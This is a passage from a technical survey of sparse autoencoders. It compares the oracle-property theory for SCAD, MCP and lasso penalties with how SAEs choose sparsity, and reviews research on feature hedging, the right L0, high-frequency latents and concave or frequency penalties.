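Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using a lower threshold of 0.5 because the concept directions were themselves estimates. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven latents never fired on its concept. Seven is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the check needs only one pass of the encoder over examples that contain the concept.

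## The oracle property and the choice of sparsity level

Every method discussed so far requires choosing λ or the number of active latents, and most of the results assume a good choice. The best-known theorem about concave penalties describes how λ should change as the sample grows for the estimator to have the oracle property. An estimator with this property finds the true support in the limit and estimates its coefficients as well as an analyst who knew the support in advance.

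### What Fan and Li proved

Fan and Li keep the number of candidate variables p fixed and let the number of independent observations n grow. They scale each column to have variance 1, so its squared length is n, and minimize half the squared error plus n times the penalty. The theorem covers general likelihoods, but least squares is the case that matters here. It assumes that the data carry information about every coefficient, which in regression means that no column is a combination of the others. As n grows, λ must satisfy two conditions:

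- λ goes to 0
- √n·λ goes to infinity.

For SCAD, the objective then has a local minimum within a distance of order 1/√n of the true coefficients, with probability approaching 1. At such a minimum, every coefficient whose true value is zero is exactly zero. The other coefficients have the same limiting normal distribution as they would if the model were fitted using only the true variables. There may be other local minima, and the theorem doesn't establish which one a solver will reach.

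The two conditions are easiest to understand when the columns are uncorrelated. Noise with standard deviation σ then gives each least squares coefficient an error of about σ/√n. As n grows, the first condition brings the threshold λ far below any fixed nonzero coefficient, while the second keeps it far above the error. Suppose σ = 1 and λ = n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000 the error is about 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1, so an irrelevant variable is selected only if noise moves its coefficient ten standard errors from zero. SCAD does not shrink coefficients above 3.7λ, which is 0.37 here, so it leaves a true coefficient of 0.5 unshrunk.

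The general proof compares the slopes of the squared error and the penalty near the true coefficients. For an irrelevant variable, the squared error has a slope of order √n and the penalty has a slope of nλ, which is larger by a factor of √n·λ, so the penalty pushes the coefficient to zero. For a relevant variable, λ eventually becomes so small that the coefficient lies on the flat part of the penalty, where the penalty has no effect.

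The lasso's penalty has no flat part, so it biases every nonzero coefficient by an amount of order λ. Keeping the error at order 1/√n therefore requires √n·λ to stay bounded, which contradicts the second condition. For this reason, Fan and Li conjectured that the lasso lacks the oracle property.

### More variables, and a stronger result

Huang and Xie (2007), in *Asymptotic oracle properties of SCAD-penalized least squares estimators*, object that an analyst could not identify the good local minimum without knowing something about the true coefficients. They instead prove the oracle property for the global minimum of the SCAD objective and let p grow. If the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n and the nonzero coefficients stay away from zero, a suitable λ exists as long as p grows more slowly than n^(1/3). Under further conditions, p can grow almost as fast as n. The nonzero coefficients may also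 shrink, but they must remain much larger than both √k·λ and √(p/n), where k is the number of true variables.

Fan and Lv go much further and allow the logarithm of p to grow as a power of n, so there can be far more variables than observations. Their result again concerns a local optimum.

The one-step result of Fan and colleagues is what they call a strong oracle property, because the estimate equals the oracle's least squares fit with high probability instead of only sharing its limiting distribution. They also bound the probability of failure at any sample size, so the result can in principle apply to a single token. For MCP with unit-length columns, the bound is the sum of three terms:

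- the probability that some starting estimate is off by more than λ
- 2(p − k)·exp(−(1 − 1/γ)²λ²/(2σ²))
- 2k·exp(−c(b − γλ)²/(2σ²)), where b is the smallest true coefficient and c is the smallest eigenvalue of XₐᵀXₐ.

We can apply this to the earlier example of an SAE with 32,768 latents in 2,304 dimensions, where 50 latents are active with strength 1 and the residual accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length. If the residual were independent noise, σ would be about 0.05. With γ = 3, keeping the middle term below 5% requires λ to be about 8σ. The theorem also requires every true coefficient to exceed (γ + 1)λ, or about 1.6, so it does not cover this token, whose coefficients are 1. Changing γ lowers this threshold only to about 1.5. For the theorem to apply, the residual would have to fall to about 4% of the squared length, and the SAE would still need a starting code with no error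 larger than λ.

### Coefficients near the detection limit

The oracle property is pointwise, meaning that it holds for each fixed set of true coefficients as the sample size n grows. How large n must be before the property describes the estimator well depends on those coefficients. Leeb and Pötscher (2007) argue in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* that this makes the property highly misleading.

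Hodges' estimator, a classical example from the 1950s, keeps a sample mean if its absolute value exceeds n^(−1/4), the threshold used above, and otherwise returns zero. At n = 10,000, a true value of 0.05 is five standard errors from zero. An ordinary significance test would almost certainly detect it, but Hodges' estimator almost always returns zero. Its squared error multiplied by n is 25, compared with 1 for the sample mean. At n = 100 million, a true value of 0.005 gives a scaled error of 2,500. For any fixed true value, the problem eventually disappears as n grows, but at every sample size the estimator does badly for some other values, and its worst-case scaled error increases with n.

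Leeb and Pötscher prove that this happens to every estimator that finds the zero coefficients with probability approaching 1. Its worst-case squared error, multiplied by n, grows without bound, while that of least squares stays bounded. Suppose the true coefficient is s/√n for some fixed s. We can't reliably distinguish it from zero however large n is, because the coefficient shrinks as fast as the noise in its estimate. An estimator that returns zero with near certainty when the truth is zero must also do so here, which gives a scaled error of s². Since s can be as large as we like, the worst-case scaled error has no upper limit.

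Leeb and Pötscher also repeated a simulation in which Fan and Li had found SCAD to be far more accurate than least squares. The original used a single set of eight coefficients, five of them zero. Leeb and Pötscher moved those five away from zero in small steps and let the range of λ grow relative to the noise, as the theorem requires. With 60 observations, SCAD's error was up to about twice that of least squares, and with 960 it was up to about three times. When λ stayed at a fixed multiple of the noise, SCAD's worst-case error remained near twice that of least squares however large the sample was, but the conditions for finding the zeros no longer held.

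*On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* shows that the adaptive lasso's worst-case error, like that of estimators with concave penalties, shrinks more slowly than 1/√n when λ is tuned for consistent selection. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) constructs simple variants of Hodges' estimator that have the oracle property, so the property is not hard to obtain.

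### Can weak activations be excluded?

The usual reply to Leeb and Pötscher is that minimum-signal conditions rule out the failure they describe. If every nonzero coefficient exceeds (γ + 1)λ, none is close enough to the threshold to cause it. This reply is valid, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption about the true coefficients, not on the estimator alone. The data cannot fully test that assumption because weak coefficients are hard to detect.

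The assumption is harder to defend for SAEs, because it has to hold for all the latents active on a token at once. If only 1% of activations were too weak, and these occurred independently, about 40% of tokens with 50 active latents would still contain at least one weak activation. A feature whose strength varies across tokens is likely to be weak on some of them.

Some information may be carried entirely by weak activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* models activations during reasoning as one stable direction plus random variation spread evenly over many other directions. If that variation has a squared length of 1 and covers 1,000 directions, each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.03. By our calculation, hard thresholding at 0.1 removes about 98% of the variation's squared length. An SAE could therefore keep the stable direction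 and discard almost everything that distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

Researchers could define a feature as present only when its strength exceeds some minimum. The residual would then include the weak activations, so it would depend on the text and be even less like independent noise.

Part of the objection also doesn't apply to SAEs. Leeb and Pötscher compare sparse estimators with least squares on all the variables, which has no unique solution when there are more latents than dimensions. They accept that some form of shrinkage usually helps when a model has many parameters relative to the sample size, but they doubt that sparsity is a good way to get it. SAEs use sparsity mainly for interpretability, which Leeb and Pötscher's measure of error doesn't include.

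### The theorem's premises in an SAE

For a single token, almost none of the premises of Fan and Li's theorem hold.

| Premise | The code of one token |
|---|---|
| The number of observations grows without limit | It is d, which the language model fixes |
| No column is a combination of the others | Some must be, because there are more latents than dimensions |
| The noise is independent of the columns | The residual contains features that the SAE missed |
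| The nonzero coefficients stay fixed as n grows | Their strengths differ between tokens |
| λ goes to 0 while √n·λ goes to infinity | With only one value of n, this rules out no choice of λ |

The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about codes, even if the dictionary is perfect. Finite-sample results, such as the strong oracle bound or Zhang's theorem, are more relevant because they at least apply at a fixed n. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, n is the 512 coordinates of each Pythia-70M activation.

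More tokens help estimate the dictionary. If the codes were known, estimating it would mean regressing each coordinate of the activation on the codes, with one observation per token. But as the number of tokens grows, training can at best approach the dictionary with the lowest expected loss at the chosen sparsity level, so more tokens will not correct the error if that dictionary is wrong.

### Choosing λ in regression

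As the earlier example with 1,000 columns showed, the λ that predicts best makes the lasso select many false variables. Concave penalties reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Fan and Li chose λ by generalized cross-validation, a formula that approximates cross-validation without repeated fitting. With 60 observations and five irrelevant variables, the lasso kept an average of 1.44 irrelevant variables and SCAD kept 0.58. Huang and Xie used the same criterion for SCAD with 500 observations and 36 irrelevant variables. When the variables were uncorrelated, SCAD usually kept only one of the 36, but it sometimes kept many more, which raised the average to almost four.

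Information criteria instead add a fixed penalty for each variable in the model. The Akaike criterion (AIC) is designed for good prediction, while the Bayesian criterion (BIC) uses a penalty that grows with the sample size. With orthonormal columns and known noise, AIC keeps a variable if its coefficient exceeds √2 standard errors in magnitude, and BIC uses a threshold of √(ln n) standard errors. AIC therefore keeps about 16% of irrelevant variables at any sample size, while BIC keeps 3.2% at n = 100 and 0.24% at n = 10,000.

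BIC's threshold meets Fan and Li's conditions because λ goes to zero while √n·λ, which equals σ√(ln n), goes to infinity. BIC can therefore find the true support in the limit. AIC's threshold fails the second condition because √n·λ stays at σ√2. But BIC has the unbounded worst-case error that Leeb and Pötscher describe, and AIC does not. Leeb and Pötscher cite Yang's 2005 proof that no selection criterion can combine BIC's consistency with the best worst-case rate of prediction error.

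Ordinary BIC would be too lenient for an SAE because its penalty for each added latent doesn't depend on the number of candidates. With d = 2,304 in place of n, the threshold is 2.8 standard errors. Even if the residual behaved like independent noise and the columns did not interfere, about 90 of 32,768 inactive latents would pass this threshold on each token. A threshold of √(2 ln m), which is 4.6 standard errors here, would exclude almost all of them.

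Researchers rarely choose an SAE's sparsity by a criterion of this kind. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports adjusting the L1 coefficient until L0 fell in a preset range of 20 to 50. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a validation sweep over four coefficients, which led to SAEs with an L0 of 219 to 301. The two projects used different models and data, so both choices could be reasonable, but neither procedure tests whether the active latents are the right ones. Reconstruction error on new text doesn't identify the right L0 either, because an SAE trained on enough tokens overfits very little, so the error generally keeps falling as L0 rises.

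### Hedging and omitted variables

An SAE that cannot represent every feature separately may distort the features it does represent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but whether it does depends on how often the two features fire together.

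| Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| 20% | 10% | The same with a weak L1 penalty; feature 1 only with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

Economists call this effect omitted-variable bias. If ability raises wages and people with more education tend to have more ability, then in a regression of wages on education alone, the coefficient on education includes some of the effect of ability. This bias equals ability's own effect on wages times the slope from regressing ability on education. In the SAE, the corresponding slope is the difference between the first two columns of the table, which is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Its sign correctly predicts what the latent learns when the L1 penalty is weak.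 When the features are independent, the offset c absorbs the average contribution of feature 2, as in regression.

In the second row, the latent's component along feature 2 was about a quarter of its component along feature 1, rather than the fifth given by the regression formula. The encoder also mixes in feature 2, which makes the latent more active when both features are present. By our calculation, this raises the best ratio to 0.24.

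Latents hedge because of the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty helps only in the third row. In that row, a latent that includes some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 appears alone, and the penalty discourages this. The penalty doesn't help in the second row because feature 2 never appears alone, or in the fourth because a negative component of feature 2 cannot make the latent fire more often.

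To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how much further the old columns moved along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still present at 65,536. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging, although it tends to increase absorption.

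### When the true dictionary reconstructs worse

Hedging can occur even when there is a latent for every feature, if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with synthetic data and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens so that the average L0 equals a chosen value.

The main experiment used 50 perpendicular features with random correlations in a 100-dimensional space, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and those for common features were the worst.

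They then built an SAE from the true features and limited it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so reconstruction error at this L0 strongly favors the wrong columns.

Mixing features in one column can reduce the average squared error. Suppose that feature 2 is present with strength 1 on 30% of the tokens where the latent for feature 1 is active, but the limit on L0 leaves it out. If the column for feature 1 is pure, the missing feature adds 0.30 to the average squared error on these tokens. If the column also includes 0.3 of feature 2, the added error falls to 0.21. The offset could provide the same benefit if feature 2 were equally common on all tokens, so mixing helps only because the two features are correlated.

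The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of mixing, because the SAE built from the true features has an offset of zero, while the trained SAE can use its offset to supply the average of whatever the limit leaves out. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller experiment with five features, they started training at the true dictionary and set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2. The columns moved away from the true features, either toward a positively correlated feature or away from a negatively correlated one.

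This undermines a standard way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower curve. Below the true L0, a perfect SAE would rank worse than one that mixes features. Part of the evidence for Gated and AbsTopK SAEs comes from such comparisons. Their lower error could come from better codes or from more effective mixing, and the plot doesn't show which.

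The SAE learned the correct features when L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11. Starting too dense therefore seems safer than starting too sparse.

### Looking for the right L0 in Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Their decoder-projection criterion projects activations onto every column, ranks the projections, and takes the nth largest, with n well above any plausible number of active features. If the columns are pure and nearly perpendicular, this projection should be close to zero, because the nth column's feature is absent. Mixed columns also contain parts of features that are present, which makes the projection larger. A simpler criterion, the average absolute cosine similarity between columns, was lowest at the true L0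 of 11 in the synthetic model with 50 features.

For BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the projection criterion was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250, whatever the value of n. For JumpReLU SAEs of the same size at that layer, it had a clear minimum in the same range only when n was about half the number of latents. At layer 5, the criterion rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200 but was nearly flat above that.

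Sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents, gives some independent support. Performance across more than 100 tasks peaked near the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, because most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

The evidence against a very low L0 is stronger than the evidence for any exact target. Both criteria assume that the right dictionary has little overlap, but related features in a language model may have similar directions, and a dictionary that separates them too far would still score well. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, the projections suggested that some latents had become purer while others had started to mix, perhaps because the best threshold differs between latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, did better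 than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

An L0 of 200 to 250 would also make the codes harder to recover. The earlier calculation, for random columns of this size, put the lasso's limit for exact support recovery at about 105 active latents. The looser compressed-sensing threshold, at the multiple of 2 where FISTA began to succeed, requires about 2,240 dimensions for 225 active latents, just under the 2,304 that Gemma 2 2B has. Anyone training an SAE may have to choose between an L0 that distorts the dictionary and one at which the right code would be hard to find even with a good solver.

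### How far the analogy with regression goes

The prediction-tuned lasso uses too many variables and the overly sparse SAE too few, but both improve their fit by misusing some variables to make up for a constraint. False variables in the lasso recover part of the signal that shrinkage removed, and mixed columns in the SAE recover part of the features that the sparsity limit left out.

Omitted-variable bias explains the sign of the mixing and why more data does not remove it. But in regression the bias affects only coefficients. Omitting a variable can bias the coefficient on education, but the education column stays the same because the analyst measured it. In an SAE the omission changes the column itself, which is the latent's direction, so the latent adds the wrong direction even on tokens where every active feature has its latent available. A regression also omits the same variable from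 every observation, while a limit on L0 omits different features on different tokens, depending on which others are stronger. A regression analyst who later measures the missing variable can add it and remove the bias, but raising L0 late in training did not fully repair the SAE.

A concave penalty does not prevent this mixing. The JumpReLU SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on Gemma 2 2B used a penalty proportional to tanh(4z) for a latent with activation z and a column of length one. This penalty is concave and almost flat for activations above 1, so it causes hardly any shrinkage there. At low L0, these SAEs had the same high projections and poor probing results as the BatchTopK SAEs.

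## Experiments with concave and L0 penalties on language models

SAEs trained with concave penalties, L0 penalties or TopK limits usually reconstruct activations better than L1-trained SAEs with the same number of active latents. Whether they find better features is less clear, partly because many of these SAEs contain latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

### Early alternatives to L1

In February 2024, Anthropic described SAEs trained with the penalty

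(A/B)·tanh(Bz)

on each latent activation z. The slope starts at A, like that of an L1 penalty with weight A, and falls toward zero as z grows. It is 42% of A at z = 1/B and 7% at z = 2/B, so the penalty barely shrinks strong activations. Anthropic's researchers suspected that shrinkage was one reason why their L1-trained SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than they had hoped.

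At the same L0, the tanh SAEs preserved more of that performance, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to latents that fired frequently. The tanh SAEs had many more of these than L1-trained SAEs, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. Varying A and B over a wide range did not help, and neither did small changes to the architecture.

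One theory was that L1 prevents such latents by penalizing strong activations. The simplest form of this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty would also eliminate them, but it did not, possibly because whether an activation is kept doesn't depend on how often the latent fires. With orthonormal columns and half the squared error in the loss, keeping a strong activation z reduces the squared-error term by about ½z² and adds a penalty of about A/B. Raising A/B from 0.5 to 2 therefore moves the cutoff from about 1 to about 2. This removes weak activations of both rare and frequent latents, but a frequent latent with strong activations remains.

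Anthropic presented these results as preliminary, without naming the language model or the size of the SAEs, and put the tanh penalty aside.

A square-root penalty, √z, gave mixed results on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The SAEs had four times as many latents as dimensions and trained on 400 million tokens. The square root preserved the language model's predictions better than L1 did at most sparsity levels, but it did worse with about 15 or fewer active latents. The biggest improvement was in the length of the reconstructions, as expected from less shrinkage. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43. But more latents fired on fewer than one token in 100,000.

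A fourth-root penalty did worse than the square-root penalty. Its slope is 89 times larger at an activation of 0.01 than at 4, compared with 20 times for the square root. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' observation that training with a very concave penalty from the start tends to get stuck.

Another early experiment, on layer 1 of GPT-2 small, replaced L1 with a smooth approximation to L0,

z/(z + 0.2)

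which approaches 1 for strong activations. Its slope at z = 1 is only 3% of its slope at zero. The loss also penalized any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Three of the five SAEs had both a lower L0 and a lower squared error than a reference SAE trained with L1. One of the three had 6% fewer active latents and 30% less error.

The improvement depended on both the smooth penalty and the term for rare latents. Without that term, at least half of the latents died and the squared error was several times higher. With the term but an ordinary L1 penalty instead of the smooth one, the error was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high.

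One of these SAEs had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the reference SAE had none. The seven latents seemed reasonably interpretable. Several tracked a token's position in the text, including one that fired most strongly on the last token.

### Training on L0 directly

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train their JumpReLU SAEs with L0 itself as the penalty. A latent's threshold has no useful gradient on a single token, but it affects the average loss over many tokens. Raising the threshold slightly stops the latent from firing on tokens whose inputs were just above it. Each lost firing lowers the penalty by λ and usually increases the squared error. The gradient of the average loss is the difference between these two effects, multiplied by the density of inputs at the threshold.

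The straight-through estimator approximates this gradient using only tokens whose inputs fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Narrowing the window reduces the bias of the estimate but makes it noisier. Because the penalty trains only the thresholds, it does not push the other weights to shrink the codes. Those weights learn only from the reconstruction error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, each on 8 billion tokens. They measured how much the language model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the loss less than Gated SAEs did, and no more than TopK SAEs did.

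In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 32,768 latents. TopK also reconstructed activations better than a ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and about as well as a Gated SAE. With 128 active latents, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

Large SAEs of this kind need protection against dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without it. They initialized each encoder direction to match its dictionary column and added the second reconstruction loss for dead latents described earlier. With these changes, only 7% of latents died in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4.

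That SAE still lost a lot of information. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on that measure, but even a poor SAE can score well on it because setting the activations to zero does so much damage.

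On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more high-frequency latents (those that fired on over 10% of tokens) than Gated SAEs did, although the difference nearly vanished in very sparse SAEs. These latents always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but 0.06% of 131,000 latents is about 78, and if each fired on only 10% of tokens, about eight would be active on an average token.

High-frequency latents may also account for part of the improvement in reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs could be close to the best that any SAE can do without such latents. If so, JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs depends on keeping those latents.

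### A penalty on firing frequency

Google DeepMind's team later explained why an L0 penalty doesn't prevent high-frequency latents. The average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so for a dictionary of fixed size the penalty controls only their mean. For example, one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000. If the frequent latent reduces the reconstruction error enough, training will keep it. Smith and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to TopK.

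The argument is correct, but it doesn't explain why L1-trained SAEs have fewer of these latents, because the average L1 penalty also rises in proportion to firing frequency. But L1 penalizes each firing more when the activation is strong, which leads back to Anthropic's theory about strong activations.

Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. For a latent with frequency f, the penalty has the form

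λ(f + f²/f₀)

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With f₀ = 0.1, for example, a latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs six times its L0 penalty, while one that fires on a thousandth of tokens incurs only 1% more. They kept the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty is too lenient on rare latents and pushes all frequencies toward the mean.

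In effect, the penalty gives frequent latents higher thresholds. One more firing adds λ(1 + 2f/f₀) to the penalty, which is 11λ for the latent that fires on half of all tokens. With orthonormal columns, the best threshold is proportional to the square root of this increase, so it would be 3.3 times as high as under L0. Reweighted L1 does the opposite when each latent has one weight based on its average activation, because it penalizes rare latents most.

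The researchers tested the penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, again with about 131,000 latents. The penalty removed most high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with a standard JumpReLU SAE at the same L0, but compared favorably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The researchers also compared automated interpretability scores. The average score over all latents showed no clear pattern. But this average can be misleading, because almost all of an SAE's latents could represent specific pairs of words while a few uninterpretable ones reconstruct everything else. So the researchers also weighted each latent's score by how often it fired. By this measure, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.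 At high L0, the scores of the new SAEs unexpectedly rose as L0 increased, and the researchers could not explain why.

They were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement overall. They had not tested it on steering or probing. The penalty might have split each frequent latent into several less frequent ones that were just as hard to interpret, and some of the original frequent latents might have been meaningful.

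A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which presents the same work, pressed this last point, arguing that splitting frequent latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the language model's features if those latents span a dense subspace that the model uses. The reader also objected that the penalty lacked a principled justification, whereas the usual sparsity penalty at least relates to the length of a description of the activations. The researchers agreed that harmful splitting was plausible but replied that an ad hoc training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what matters. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do.

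The team nevertheless used a frequency penalty on a much larger scale in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), training JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They penalized the squared difference between L0 and a target value, and added a separate penalty on high-frequency latents. No latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, more frequent latents were still slightly less interpretable. McDougall and colleagues do not report what happened to the information that latents above the 10% level would have carried.

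### Defects or dense features?

The main evidence for keeping high-frequency latents is a retraining experiment in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned far fewer high-frequency latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents did not have this effect. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and training an ordinary SAE for longer did not eliminate its high-frequency latents.

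High-frequency latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. We would expect this if a dense feature can be positive or negative, because a nonnegative SAE needs two latents to represent it. If the feature's strength followed a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation twice the latents' threshold, each latent in the pair would fire on 31% of tokens.

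Sun and colleagues identified the likely role of some of these latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is information a language model always needs. One pair in layer 25 follows the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, and removing the direction of one latent in the pair changed that entropy. About a fifth of the high-frequency latents in this layer promote or suppress words that start with a particular letter.

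Other latents seem to change their meaning from one text to another. In the middle layers, some opposite pairs switch when the topic changes. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such a pair moved the model's writing toward the matching topic. A language model judge then assessed which latent the new writing resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when shown examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when shown examples from other texts. A standard interpretability test combines examples from many texts, so it could rate such a latent as meaningless even if the steered model uses it.

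The retraining experiment shows that high-frequency latents reconstruct something specific in the activations, but it doesn't show that each latent is a feature. As with features that always fire together, the data may determine the subspace but not the columns within it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that different training runs find the same high-frequency subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also think that some high-frequency latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They could explain fewer than half of the high-frequency latents.

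The evidence is therefore stronger for dense subspaces than for the individual latents. In that case, a frequency penalty doesn't solve the underlying problem, because it forces the SAE to either break up the subspace or lose part of it. Sun and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could instead represent the dense subspace separately, without a sparsity penalty.

### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that brought back the tanh penalty and combined it with a JumpReLU encoder instead of the ReLU that had been usual until then. For a column of length one, the penalty on an activation z is λ·tanh(4z). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later used the same form on Gemma 2 2B.

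Unlike an L0 penalty trained only through the thresholds, the tanh penalty has an ordinary gradient with respect to the encoder weights, so it can reduce weak activations directly. Anthropic also let the straight-through gradient reach all the weights instead of only the thresholds.

The encoder's initial offsets make the code very dense at the start of training, with about 10,000 latents firing on each token. λ then rises linearly from zero to its final value, about 20 by default, over all of training, so latents have time to learn useful directions before the penalty becomes strong. This schedule is also consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later finding that starting too dense is safer than starting too sparse.

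Another term applies a small penalty to latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient that the rest of the loss may not provide. A typical latent is inactive on nearly every token, so the weight on this term has to be tiny. Anthropic used 0.000003, and its researchers found the term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

Anthropic had not tested most of these choices separately, so we can't conclude from the recipe that tanh works better than L0. The researchers also didn't report how interpretable the latents were or how often they fired. We therefore don't know whether the recipe solved the problem that led Anthropic to set aside the tanh penalty a year earlier.

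### The absence of SCAD and MCP

We searched arXiv for SAEs trained with SCAD or MCP and found none. The closest tests use other penalties from the same family, such as p-annealing. In *Aligned Training* (2026), p-annealing left about 27% of latents dead on Pythia-160M.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses a form of adaptive lasso. Each latent has its own L1 weight, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the latent's running average activation and stays between 0.01 and 10. The paper also adds a small penalty on squared activations, because training often collapsed without it. The weights stay at 1 early in training so that useful latents don't die before they become established.

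The table compares this method with TopK on layer 3 of Pythia-70M (4,096 latents) and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B (131,072 latents).

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2% | 7% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 14% | 1% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12% | 3% | 90% | 85% |
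| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88% | 55% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80% | 45% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80% | 39% | 66% | 47% |

The adaptive method kept more latents alive in five of the six comparisons, but it always reconstructed worse. Even that advantage is doubtful, because no SAE in this experiment had the auxiliary loss that TopK SAEs normally use to revive dead latents. With such a loss and a suitable initialization, Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in a far larger dictionary.

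Adaptive weights did not eliminate shrinkage either. On Pythia-70M with 128 active latents, the adaptive method scored 0.88 on a measure where 1 means no shrinkage, compared with 0.95 for TopK. Some of this difference probably reflects the adaptive method's less complete reconstruction. But weights based on a latent's average activation also shrink its strong activations as much as its weak ones.

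Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to stronger penalties on highly active ones. But their formula gives latents with higher average activation a lower L1 weight, so the cause of this result is unclear.

We can learn little about MCP from this experiment. MCP would depend on the activation on each token and would not shrink strong activations, whatever the latent's average activation. The tanh penalty is a closer substitute because it is also concave and nearly flat for strong activations. MCP could differ from tanh mainly through its matching activation function.

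### Sparsity penalties for TopK SAEs

A TopK SAE needs no penalty to limit L0, but a penalty might still improve its latents. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested two penalties on the positive inputs to the TopK step. The SAEs had 8,192 latents and kept 32, 64 or 128 of them per image. So far the evidence comes only from vision models.

The first penalty is an L1 penalty on inputs that TopK sets to zero. It applies only to latents that TopK selects for at least one other image in the batch, because penalizing the rest could kill them. It trains a latent to respond weakly to images for which it isn't needed. Because it doesn't act directly on the activations in the final code, it avoids the usual source of shrinkage.

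The second penalty divides the sum of the inputs by the square root of their sum of squares. Doubling all the inputs leaves this ratio unchanged, so an SAE cannot lower the penalty by scaling down its code. For inputs of 3 and 1, the penalty pushes the smaller one down and the larger one up, whereas SCAD and MCP stop pushing large coefficients down but never push them up.

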